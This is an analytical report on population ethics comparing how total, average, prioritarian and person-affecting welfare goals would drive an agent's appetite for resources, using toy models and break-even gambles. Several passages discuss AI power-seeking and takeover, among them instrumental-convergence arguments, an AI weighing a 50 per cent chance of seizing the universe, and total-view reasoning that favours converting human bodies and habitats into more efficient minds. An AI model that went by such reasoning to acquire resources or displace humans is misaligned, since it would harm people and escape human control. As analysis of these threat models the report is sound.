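# How total, average, prioritarian and person-affecting welfare goals differ in their appetite for resources

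## What it means for a welfare goal to want resources

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares worlds in which different people exist, or different numbers of them. Philosophers usually test its theories on human choices, such as whether to have children or how much to spend on preventing extinction. But suppose an agent, such as a civilisation or a very capable AI system, cared only about welfare and could act on that concern at any scale. How much of the universe it would use, and how quickly it would try to get it, would depend on how its goal adds up welfare across minds, which four well-known theories do differently.

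Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, measured as a number, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad. Resources are the matter and energy that an agent can use to create or sustain minds. Saying that a goal "wants resources" is shorthand for saying that an agent who pursued only that goal would rather control a large stock of resources than a small one.

### Why almost any goal favours resources

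An agent with almost any large goal has a reason to acquire resources, because nearly everything it could try to do takes matter and energy, as proving theorems takes computers and building cathedrals takes stone. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made an early version of this argument about AI systems, and it doesn't depend on greed or malice. It applies to benevolent goals too. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observed that stars are now heating empty space with energy that an advanced civilisation could have used to sustain worthwhile lives. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, the more cautious of Bostrom's assumptions, our local supercluster of galaxies has room for about 10^23 of them. An agent that wants lives to go well, and that counts new lives as a gain, has a use for every one of those stars.

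Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also gives a formal argument for the general claim. The paper models an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and whose final goals are unknown to the observer. Each position the agent might occupy gives it a choice of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. One position is stronger than another if every lottery available from the weaker position lies strictly inside the range available from the stronger one. From the stronger position, the agent can improve on the weaker position's best lottery by shifting a little probability from an outcome it ranks lower to one it ranks higher. This works for any goal except complete indifference. It also means that the agent would run some risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

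Money, energy and computing power plausibly put an agent in the strong position, though Tarsney concedes that this requires considerable idealisation, since real options nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. The theorem also doesn't settle how large a risk is acceptable. That depends on the goal, and the welfare theories differ on it.

The main recent dissent, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), concerns a later step. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that resources or power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue them, and that it will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many things Thorstad wants, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and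 the rule of law also matter. This seems right. An agent with several goals can stop far short of what any one of them would recommend, and a formula for value is not enough to predict what a particular machine will do. But the objection does not refute the first claim, which is the only one needed to compare how much good more resources would do according to each welfare theory.

### Four ways of adding up welfare

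A world with n lives has welfare levels w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. Each theory combines these levels into a single value V for the world.

On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, write total welfare as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average quality of life. A world of 100 people at welfare 10 and a world of 200 people at welfare 5 both have a total of 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view.

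The average view divides that sum by the number of lives:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The first of the two worlds is now better, by 10 to 5. The count n includes everyone who ever lives, not only the people alive at a given moment.

The prioritarian view is again a sum, but a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it as

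V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

where f is a function that always rises but is concave, which for a prioritarian means that it rises less and less steeply. The square root will do as an example for positive welfare levels. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one unit of value, and it then takes a rise from 4 all the way to 9 to add another. One detail of f deserves more care than it usually gets. If f(0) is zero, a neutral life adds nothing to the world. Subtract a constant from f, and every new life has to clear a bar before it counts as an improvement, which is a different theory of when to create people. The version used here sets f(0) at zero.

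The person-affecting view keeps the sum and restricts who is in it:

V = the sum of wᵢ over those people i who exist, or will exist whatever the agent does

The philosopher Jan Narveson, in a slogan that Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill quote, favours making people happy but is "neutral about making happy people", so he doesn't count creating a happy person as a gain in itself. The set of people the formula sums over depends on the choice at hand, because somebody who will exist under every option in one choice might be a merely possible person in another. Many defenders of the view add that creating a miserable life is bad, even though creating a happy one isn't good. The plain formula leaves this out, but that makes no difference for an agent that would only ever create good lives.

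The total and prioritarian views are additive, meaning that each life adds its own amount to the value of the world, whatever other lives there are. The average view is not additive, because the effect of adding a life depends on how well off everyone else is. For example, adding a life at welfare 6 raises an average of 5 but lowers an average of 7.

The total and average views rank any two worlds with the same number of people in the same order, even if different people live in them, because total welfare is then the average multiplied by that fixed number. Suppose two people can either both have welfare 4, or have 9 and 0. The totals are 8 and 9 and the averages are 4 and 4.5, so both views favor the unequal outcome. So does the person-affecting view, since the same two people exist either way. Only the prioritarian view that adds up the square roots of each person's welfare favors the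 equal outcome, because 2 + 2 is greater than 3 + 0.

The total and average views disagree only when the agent can change how many minds there are, but then they disagree sharply. Tarsney and Thomas give a simple case in which there are ten billion people, all at welfare 1. An agent can leave things alone, raise everyone to welfare 2, or create some number of new people at welfare 1.5 (100 billion in the table below). The rows for the prioritarian view (with the square root for f) and the person-affecting view extend their case using the formulas above.

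| View | Leave things alone | Raise existing people to 2 | Add 100 billion people at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 billion | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Prioritarian | 10 billion | 14 billion | 132 billion |
| Person-affecting | 10 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion |

As more new people are added, the third column grows without limit on the total and prioritarian views. On the average view it rises towards 1.5 and never reaches 2, however many people are added. On the person-affecting view it doesn't change. These theories can agree about how to run a hospital but disagree completely about how to use a galaxy, because a large stock of resources can be used to create minds, among other things.

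### How much, and how soon

"Wanting the universe" can mean two things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the other. Resource appetite is how much better, by a goal's standard, it is to control a large stock of resources than a small one. Haste is the share of the goal's attainable value that is lost for each year that expansion is delayed. Getting a dying patient to hospital is a goal with a lot of haste but very little appetite, because it requires one ambulance now and a thousand next year would be no use.

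A goal can also want a lot of resources without being in a hurry to get them, and physics makes this likely for some goals. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but slowly relative to the total. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that the region a civilisation could still affect shrinks in volume by about one part in five billion a year, which amounts to three galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the region, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. A one-year pause would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of ever setting out by one part in five billion.

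Bostrom argued that for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare, cutting the risk of permanent failure by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, so safety matters far more than speed. Although the physics is the same, a person-affecting goal justifies less delay, because the people whose welfare counts grow old and die in the meantime. Discounting welfare merely because it comes later adds another reason for haste.

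### A measure that survives rescaling

A value function ranks worlds, and ranks gambles between worlds by their expected value. Multiplying every number by a thousand, or adding seven to all of them, leaves every ranking unchanged, so the size of the numbers can't measure a goal's appetite for resources. In the table above, the best option adds 150 billion on the total view and 1 on the average view, but this doesn't show that the total view has 150 billion times the appetite. An advocate of the average view could multiply its values by a trillion without changing what the view recommends. Tarsney uses the same freedom to rescale any agent's utilities to the range from 0 to 1, without loss of generality, given a finite set of possible outcomes.

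Ratios of differences in value stay the same under any rescaling, so a change that improves the world three times as much as another still does so afterwards. Tarsney and Thomas treat such ratios as the meaningful way to say how much better one world is than another. A measure of appetite for resources should therefore be a ratio of this kind, and gambles provide a natural one.

Offer an agent a small stock of resources for certain, or else a gamble that yields a large stock with probability p and nothing otherwise. The break-even probability is the value of p at which the goal ranks the two options equal. Setting the expected value of the gamble equal to the value of the small stock gives

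p = [V(small) − V(nothing)] / [V(large) − V(nothing)]

The break-even probability stays the same if we add a constant to V, which cancels inside each bracket, or multiply V by a constant, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. A lower break-even probability means a greater appetite for resources, because the agent would give up a sure thing for a smaller chance of the large stock.

If a goal is linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources allow twice the value at any scale, its break-even probability is the small stock divided by the large one. For such a goal, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) puts the value of an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way at one 20-billionth of the best feasible future's, which would use about 20 billion galaxies. An agent with that goal would trade a guaranteed Milky Way for any chance above one in 20 billion of getting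 all 20 billion galaxies. For a goal with diminishing returns, the break-even probability is higher than the ratio of the stocks. If a goal saturates, so that its value approaches a ceiling and further resources add almost nothing, the break-even probability may be close to 1.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI system that believes it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the entire universe. If its utility is linear in resources, nobody can buy it off with less than half the universe, but a tiny offer may be enough if its utility has sharply diminishing returns. One curve in the paper is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. On that curve, $394 yields 98 per cent of the maximum utility, so the system would prefer a certain $394 to a gamble between unlimited wealth and nothing unless its chance of winning were at least 98 per cent.

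The break-even probability assumes that the goal ranks gambles by expected value, which rules out theories on which some worlds cannot be compared. Forethought defines quantities of value by gambles against extinction in much the same way, and accepts the same restriction. The measure also needs a value for getting nothing. A world with no lives has no average welfare, so the average view yields a break-even probability only if some lives exist anyway. Each break-even probability applies to a particular pair of stocks, and is meaningless unless both the certain stock and the one being gambled for are stated.

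Haste is the value lost through a year's delay divided by the value attainable. If both are measured from the same baseline of getting nothing, haste is already a share and needs no such correction.

### The size of the prize

The large stock in these comparisons is the reachable universe, the region a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle still get to. Ord works out its size from the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. A light signal sent today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, but nothing farther away. This region holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. With a middle figure of 10^22 stars and a human population of about 8 billion, there are over a trillion stars for each person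 now alive.

Several things could shrink this estimate. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth of the matter. Other civilisations may have got to some of it first. About 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use much of either. If the standard model is wrong about accelerating expansion, the calculation has to be redone. Still, a thousandth of 10^22 stars is more than a billion stars per person. A thousandfold error would matter a great deal to an agent whose goal is linear in resources and hardly at all to one whose goal saturates early.

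### A toy model of one mind

To turn stocks of resources into welfare, the comparison needs some account of what a single mind gets out of them. The model that follows is this report's own illustration. It comes from no source and makes no claim to describe real minds. Its use is that it is simple enough to work through by hand, under each theory in turn. A mind given r units of resources has welfare

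u(r) = 10(r − 1)/(r + 1)

With one unit of resources, the mind's welfare is zero, so its life is neither good nor bad. With less than one unit the life is bad, and with more it is good. Welfare never reaches 10, however many resources the mind has, because it always falls short by 20/(r + 1), where r is the number of units.

| Units for one mind | Welfare | Gain from one further unit |
|---|---|---|
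| 0.5 | −3.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 99 | 9.8 | 0.002 |
| 999 | 9.98 | 0.00002 |

For a sense of scale, let one unit be one kilowatt of power for a life of 100 years. Ord puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts, or 1.5 kilowatts per person, which is the same order of magnitude as one unit. The model would give a person using that average amount a welfare of 2, but this is not an estimate of how people's lives are actually going. The Sun gives off 4 × 10^26 watts, enough to supply 4 × 10^23 units at any one time. Ord's figure for the reachable universe is 4 × 10^46 watts, or 4 × 10^43 units, counting only starlight.

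The curve is based on the assumptions that every mind gets the same welfare from the same resources and that welfare levels off early. The first is surely false of real animals and people, and might be false of artificial minds. Whether the second is true of every possible mind is open to dispute, and the answer changes some of the comparisons a good deal.

Replacing the number 10 with 1,000 would only change the units of welfare. Every break-even probability would stay the same, provided the prioritarian restates f in the new units. Adding the same constant to the value of every possible world would also leave the probabilities unchanged. But adding 5 to the welfare of every life in a world adds 5n to its total, where n is the number of lives, and the agent may be able to change n. The assumption that a mind needs one full unit of resources before its life is worth living can therefore affect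 the results. For the same reason, an absent mind must not be counted as a mind with no resources, because the formula would give it a welfare of −10 when nobody exists to have any welfare.

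## Total welfare and the value of every added mind

The best case for the total view starts with a barren planet. Most people would agree that the planet would be better if it were full of flourishing lives. Now suppose there is a second barren planet, so far from the first that their inhabitants would never hear of each other. Filling it with equally good lives seems worth doing for the same reason. It is hard to see why happy strangers elsewhere should weaken that reason, since the new lives are just as good for the people who live them. If the same is true of every further planet, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it.

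It is hard to give no weight to how many people exist. As *Population Ethics* points out, almost everyone would prefer our world of about 8 billion people to a world with only one, slightly happier, inhabitant. The total view extends that preference without limit, so an agent who held the view would have a use for every galaxy it could reach.

### Copying a good life

Suppose a stock of resources is enough to create one life with positive welfare w. Then k times the stock is enough to create k such lives, with total welfare kw. An agent with the larger stock might find a better use for it than making copies, but it can always achieve at least kw. So the most total welfare an agent can produce grows at least in proportion to its resources.

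More generally, let M(R) be the greatest total welfare obtainable from R units of resources. An agent with R + S units can always split them into two piles and do its best with each, so

M(R + S) ≥ M(R) + M(S)

This inequality implies nothing about how much one mind gains from extra resources. A second house may do very little for someone who already has one, but somebody else could live in it.

The argument gives a lower bound on how fast value grows. An upper bound requires the further assumption that a unit of resources can yield at most some amount of welfare, c, so that M(R) never exceeds cR. Together, these bounds make value approximately linear in resources at large scales. Forethought briefly considers goals whose value grows faster than that and rejects them as very implausible, partly because they would justify accepting a high risk of extinction in exchange for settling space slightly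 faster.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that new resources are about as useful as old ones, which seems safe for galaxies because the universe looks much the same everywhere at large scales. The second is that a copy of a life counts as much as the original. Someone who values variety may feel that the millionth identical life adds nothing, however much the person living it enjoys it. On the total view, it adds as much as the first. An agent that wanted to satisfy both views could vary the lives it made, probably with little loss of welfare.

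### The best size for a mind

In the toy model, a mind with r units of resources has welfare u(r) = 10(r − 1)/(r + 1), which levels off early. An agent with only one mind to look after would soon run out of ways to help it. But an agent that can choose how many minds to make can divide R units into equal shares of r, which gives R/r minds and a total of

V = R × u(r)/r = R × 10(r − 1)/(r(r + 1))

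The best share maximizes u(r)/r. Setting the derivative to zero gives r² − 2r − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is r = 1 + √2, or about 2.41 units. Each mind then has a welfare of 4.14, so each unit of resources yields 1.72 of welfare. The table shows what an agent could do with 1,000 units.

| Units per mind | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 667 | 2 | 1,333 |
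| 2.41 | 414 | 4.14 | 1,716 |
| 3 | 333 | 5 | 1,667 |
| 9 | 111 | 8 | 889 |
| 99 | 10 | 9.8 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.98 | 10 |

The agent stops giving a mind more resources at 2.41 units because, at that level, further resources raise the mind's welfare at a rate of 1.72 per unit, the same rate the agent would get by making new minds. Above that level, making new minds adds more welfare per unit.

Doubling the stock to 2,000 units doubles the best total, from 1,716 to 3,431. If everything went to a single mind, doubling the stock would raise the total only from 9.98 to 9.99. Because each mind's welfare levels off early, the agent has a reason to make many modest minds, but not to stop acquiring resources.

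### How many minds the stars could support

Bostrom made the best-known estimate of how many minds could exist in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform roughly 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. That would allow 10^25 simulated minds per star, or 10^38 in the supercluster. If each life lasts a century, then leaving the supercluster unused for a century means that about 10^38 potential lives are never lived, or 10^29 for every second of delay. Bostrom's more cautious figure, 10^23 biological humans alive at one time, is 10^15 times smaller.

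These were meant as lower bounds. Bostrom knew of a larger estimate, a loss of 10^46 lives a century, which another researcher had calculated from the rate at which entropy increases. But that estimate depends on a civilisation making good use of all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives a figure for all the resources a civilisation might eventually reach: at least 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives.

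Any of these inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and simulated minds might have no welfare. But an error in the estimate for the brain changes the number of minds around one star and the number around 10^13 stars by the same factor, so it changes the total at stake without changing the agent's willingness to gamble for it.

Bostrom's argument that unused stars are an enormous loss requires a goal that treats welfare as aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other people are happy too, and that doesn't discount welfare for coming later. The argument doesn't require welfare to consist of pleasure, and Bostrom allows for flourishing, meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. The goal also doesn't have to be wholly aggregative. It can give some weight to diversity, which may get harder to add as the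 population grows, provided that a significant part of the goal is aggregative. At a large enough scale, the aggregative part will outweigh any part that stops growing.

### One part in 20 billion

Value on the total view is approximately linear in resources, so Forethought's one-in-20-billion figure applies to it. A 1 in 20 billion chance of getting all the reachable galaxies is as good as getting the Milky Way for certain, however much welfare each unit of resources yields. Similarly, getting one star out of 10^22 for certain is as good as a 1 in 10^22 chance of getting them all. On Ord's figures for humanity's power use and for reachable starlight, a secure supply of energy at today's rate of use for as long as the stars last would be as good as a chance of about 3 in 10^34 of getting all that starlight.

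Forethought adds the condition that the other galaxies wouldn't otherwise go to extremely good ends. A total-view agent wants good lives to exist but doesn't care who creates them. If another civilisation would use the remaining galaxies just as well, the agent gains nothing by taking them. It wants control only to the extent that it expects others to do worse, though an agent with exacting standards might expect that of nearly everyone.

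In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI system converting the accessible universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, which would probably kill all humans. He suggests preserving the Milky Way for us, giving up only a tiny fraction of the total, and says this is consistent with placing great weight on morality. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He argues that only the Milky Way can matter to the comparison, because the rest of the universe is the same under either option. Preserving it for us might mean 10^24 thriving beings there instead of 10^45 even happier ones. Haggstrom suggests that excusing this by pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder on the grounds that 7 billion other people are still alive.

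Haggstrom also prefers the preserve, but is right that the total view counts it as a colossal loss, because lives that exist under both options drop out of an additive comparison. The fraction of resources set aside matters only when the agent risks ending up with nothing. Promising humans the Milky Way would then be worthwhile if it raised the agent's chance of getting everything else by more than one part in 20 billion of its previous value.

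### The most value from each unit

An agent with a linear goal must use resources very efficiently as well as control them. If each parcel of matter contributes to value independently of the rest, some arrangement of matter yields more value per unit than any other, and the best possible world consists of as many copies of it as will fit. Forethought leaves open what that arrangement would be. It might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. An agent that used the whole reachable universe at 1 per cent of the best efficiency would create no more value than one that used 200 million galaxies perfectly. In the toy model, giving each mind 99 units loses 94 per cent of the attainable value, even though every mind has a wonderful life.

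How strict this is depends on how much better the best use of matter is than the others. Forethought argues that the distribution of value across uses is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest. Part of the evidence is a survey in which over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support for a claim about every possible mind, because the survey covers only intensity as humans remember it and doesn't measure the resources needed to produce each experience. A better argument is that someone unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail should expect one on average, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average. Most matter, such as rock and thin gas, clearly produces no welfare now.

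Philosophers use the term "hedonium" for the arrangement of resources that would produce welfare most efficiently if welfare is pleasure. Carl Shulman introduced the term in 2012, according to *Hedonium*. Human beings are unlikely to be close to that efficient. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists several ways in which digital minds could get more welfare out of the same resources. They need no housing or food, and they don't fall ill. Engineers could also free them from the boredom and tolerance that wear down human pleasures. In the paper's hypothetical, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give digital minds 120 times as much life per unit of energy.

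There is also little reason to expect human-sized minds to produce the most welfare from given resources. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, Shulman and Bostrom argue, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, the greatest total comes from a few giant ones. Minds like ours would be best only if this relationship changed sharply near our own size, which would be quite a coincidence. The replication argument applies in every case, since even an agent that prefers giant minds can make twice as many of them with twice the resources.

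Shulman and Bostrom write that once highly efficient digital minds exist, the simple utilitarian verdict is to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". A human body, a farm and a forest are all arrangements of matter, and the total view favours converting each one if the same matter could support more welfare in another form. The same reasoning applies to any digital mind that falls short of the best design, so the verdict doesn't depend on ill will towards humans or a low opinion of human lives.

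A total-view agent could still have reasons outside the sum of welfare to leave people alone. For example, it might need their cooperation. It might also follow rules against killing or theft, since a theory of which worlds are better does not by itself make every means of reaching them permissible.

### Thresholds and barely good lives

The total view's most famous problem is the kind of lives that a large stock of resources might support. The view implies that for any world, however happy, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a billion people at welfare 10 have a total welfare of 10 billion, while a trillion people at welfare 0.02 have a total of 20 billion.

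Defenders of the total view reply that human intuition is bad at very large numbers, and that a life barely worth living is still worth living. They also have an argument that doesn't start from totals, which Parfit called the mere addition paradox. If 100 people have welfare 10, adding 100 more at welfare 8 without affecting anyone else surely makes the world no worse. Moving all 200 people to 9.1 then raises both total and average welfare and removes the inequality, so it looks like an improvement. It follows that 200 people at 9.1 are better than 100 at 10, or at least no worse. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. This Repugnant Conclusion is a real objection to the total view, but *Population Ethics* explains that several impossibility theorems show no theory can satisfy every principle that people find attractive here.

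A total-welfare agent can have the same appetite for resources whether or not it favours barely good lives. In the toy model, it doesn't favour them. A mind needs a full unit of resources to reach welfare zero, so making many poor minds wastes most of the stock on upkeep, and the best plan gives each mind a welfare of 4.14. If the curve is instead u(r) = 10r/(r + 1), minds need no upkeep. With 1,000 units, a thousand minds at welfare 5 then have a total of 5,000, but a million minds at welfare 0.01 have a total of about 9,990. Spreading the resources even more thinly brings the total closer to 10,000, so this agent would fill the universe with barely good lives. In both cases, doubling the stock doubles the total welfare the agent can achieve.

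Critical-level views give the same answer from the other direction. They count only the welfare above some threshold α, so that a world of N people with average welfare Q has the value

V = N × (Q − α)

The total view is the special case in which α is zero. If α is well above the level of a barely good life, no number of such lives can make up for the loss of a happier population, and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. In the toy model with its original curve, each mind now contributes u(r) − α, and the agent chooses the r that maximizes (u(r) − α)/r.

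| Threshold α | Units per mind | Welfare of each mind | Minds from 1,000 units | Value per unit | Break-even probability, Milky Way against everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 4.14 | 414 | 1.72 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 5 | 6.46 | 7.32 | 155 | 0.36 | 1 in 20 billion |
| 9 | 38.5 | 9.49 | 26 | 0.013 | 1 in 20 billion |

A higher threshold leads to fewer and happier minds. Value per unit falls by a factor of more than a hundred from the first row to the last, but the break-even probability doesn't change, because the value of the agent's best plan is still proportional to its resources. The exception is a threshold of 10 or more, which no mind in the model could exceed, so an agent with that goal would make no minds.

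A threshold can make it better to create one miserable life than many decent ones. With α at 5, a hundred people at welfare 4 lower the value of the world by 100, while one person at welfare −10 lowers it by only 15. An agent with this goal would also count an existing person at welfare 2 as a loss, however glad that person was to be alive. Critical-range views soften this by replacing the single threshold with a band, within which adding a life is neither better nor worse than not adding it. If all the new lives are above the band, every threshold within it gives the same break-even probability, so these views don't reduce the appetite for resources either.

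The Repugnant Conclusion therefore affects what an agent would build, but hardly affects how many resources it would want. It could matter indirectly, because someone repelled by it might decide that there is a limit to how much good adding more minds can do. Unlike a threshold, such a limit can end the appetite for resources.

### Tiny chances of enormous worlds

The low break-even probability is an objection to the total view. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people in our solar system, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. The alternative is a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If the utopia uses one star out of 10^22, a linear goal favours the gamble over a guaranteed utopia by a factor of about 10^17. Most people find this clearly absurd.

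Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism: for any good that an agent could have for certain, there is a better gamble that almost always yields nothing but offers a tiny chance of something greater. The total view leads to fanaticism only if the agent also ranks gambles by their expected value and there is no limit to how much welfare is possible. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a potion that will almost certainly kill you, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving you, your family and your friends each a happy life of a trillion years. The expected gain is a thousand years each, so if you rank gambles by expected value, you should drink it.

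One reply is to accept the conclusion. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. Someone who starts with a certain good could make a series of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten but lowers the chance of winning it by 1 per cent of its current value. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 1,150 of them the chance is down to 0.001 per cent, and the person is left with a fanatical gamble. Avoiding this requires a point at which a minute drop in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, and it is hard to believe that such a point exists.

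Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including events in ancient Egypt. For example, if extra welfare matters less the more there has already been, learning that the ancient Egyptians were much happier than we thought could change which gamble we should take today. This is especially awkward for anyone drawn to the total view by the example of the two planets, which relied on the idea that distant lives make no difference to the value of new ones. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson has since defended the argument against objections from other philosophers.

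These arguments are stronger as objections to the intuition against fanaticism than as support for fanaticism itself. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* concludes that the intuition, in its full generality, conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. But it also finds that arguing for even a weak version of fanaticism requires considerably more contentious premises. It is reasonable to think that the intuition can't be entirely right and still not want to bet the solar system on a 0.001 per cent chance.

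An agent could keep the total view and ignore very small probabilities, but its appetite for resources would still be enormous by ordinary standards. If it ignored everything below one in a million, it would turn down a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all the galaxies, but it would still give up a guarantee of the Milky Way for a one-in-100,000 chance of getting them all.

Taking fanaticism fully seriously might give a goal that is linear in theory diminishing returns in practice. A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, observes that a classical utilitarian might care less about filling the reachable universe than about the small chance of producing infinite value, perhaps through undiscovered physics. An agent with that aim would try the most promising approach first and then less and less likely ones, so each further galaxy would add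 less to its chance of success than the one before. Forethought is unsure how far this goes, because an agent that did find a way to produce infinite value might then want every galaxy in order to produce as much of it as possible.

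## Prioritarian welfare and the weight given to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a family choosing between the city, where their sick child would get treatment, and a suburb that their healthy child would enjoy much more. Derek Parfit put numbers on this choice in a 1991 lecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts. In the city, the healthy child has welfare 20 and the sick child 10. In the suburb, they have 25 and 9. The total view favours the suburb, by 34 to 30, but it seems reasonable for a parent to choose the city.

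One reason to choose the option that helps the ill child is that inequality is bad. Parfit thought this was the wrong reason, because it implies that things would get better in one way if the healthy child fell ill too, although nobody would gain. He proposed instead that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. What counts is how badly off the person is in absolute terms, just as climbers at high altitude would find it equally hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

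The prioritarian formula adds up f(welfare) over all lives, where f is a concave function that determines how much priority the worse off get. The square root gives them too little priority to favour moving the family to the city, which scores 7.63 against 8.00 for the suburb. The function f(w) = 1 − e^(−w), which is zero for a neutral life and levels off just below 1 for a very good one, ranks the city higher.

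There is also a good argument for using a sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ranking of outcomes for a fixed group of people must be prioritarian if it meets six conditions: it is impartial, depends only on their welfare, counts every gain as good, favours transfers from the better off to the worse off, ignores people whom the choice doesn't affect, and never jumps when welfare changes only slightly.

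### Why a concave f doesn't limit the appetite

A prioritarian agent can keep wanting more resources despite diminishing returns to welfare, because it applies a concave curve to each life separately and then adds up the results. Forethought's easily satisfied AI system, which would take $394 over a gamble for unlimited wealth, instead applied a concave curve to everything it owned. When the number of equally good lives doubles, the sum of the square roots of each life's welfare also doubles, while the square root of total welfare grows by only 41 per cent.

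This holds even if there is a ceiling on what each life can contribute. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, defends a version of prioritarianism with such a ceiling to avoid the conclusion that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one consisting of a single individual with enormous welfare. On Stroppa's view, the importance of one life approaches a limit, but the combined importance of many lives can grow without limit. With f(w) = 1 − e^(−w), a trillion excellent lives are worth almost a trillion.

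So the replication argument applies here as it did to the total view, because twice the resources can support twice as many lives of the same quality. Priority does change what an agent would build. In the toy model, where a mind with r units of resources has welfare u(r) = 10(r − 1)/(r + 1), an agent that values each life at the square root of its welfare picks the r that maximizes √u(r)/r. Setting the derivative to zero gives r² − r − 1 = 0, so each mind gets (1 + √5)/2 units, or about 1.62.

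| Function f(w) | Units per mind | Welfare of each | Minds from 1,000 units | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (total view) | 2.41 | 4.14 | 414 | 1,716 |
| √w | 1.62 | 2.36 | 618 | 1,459 |
| 1 − e^(−w) | 1.43 | 1.77 | 700 | 1,236 |

With the square root, the same resources support about 49 per cent more minds, each with a little over half the welfare. The agent accepts a 15 per cent loss of total welfare because a little welfare in a new life counts for more than the same amount added to a life that is already going well. If f(w) is w to the power k, the best allotment is k + √(k² + 1) units of resources per mind. This approaches one unit, at which life is neutral, as k falls towards zero. An agent with extreme priority for the worse off would therefore fill the universe with minds whose lives are barely better than neutral.

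In every row, doubling the stock doubles the value of the best plan. A one in 20 billion chance of getting all the reachable galaxies is still as good as a guaranteed Milky Way.

### When nobody new can exist

Giving priority to the worse off reduces the appetite for resources if the population is fixed. When a person's contribution is the square root of their welfare, it reaches 99 per cent of its ceiling at a welfare of 9.8, which takes about 100 units of resources. Without priority, reaching 99 per cent takes 199 units.

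The same is true of gambles. Suppose everyone has one unit, and an agent can either give each person three units for certain, which brings their welfare to 5, or gamble on a stock large enough to bring everyone's welfare close to 10. If the gamble fails, everyone stays where they are. Without priority, the gamble breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success. With priority, using the square root of welfare, that rises to √5/√10, or 71 per cent.

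This extra caution depends on applying f to the welfare people actually end up with. Some prioritarians apply it to each person's expected welfare instead. Everyone in this gamble has the same prospects, so on their view the break-even probability goes back to 50 per cent.

Each version has an awkward consequence. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine a patient who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment. One treatment would leave her at welfare 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight, and another at 2 or 10. The second is better for her on average, but applying the square root to the outcomes favours the first, by 2.32 to 2.29. It seems odd to refuse someone a gamble that is in her own interest when nobody else is affected. Applying the square root to expected welfare instead favours tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets welfare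 81 and which gets 25, even when both could have 50 for certain. Yet whichever way the coin lands, a prioritarian will think the result worse than 50 each.

### Where f crosses zero

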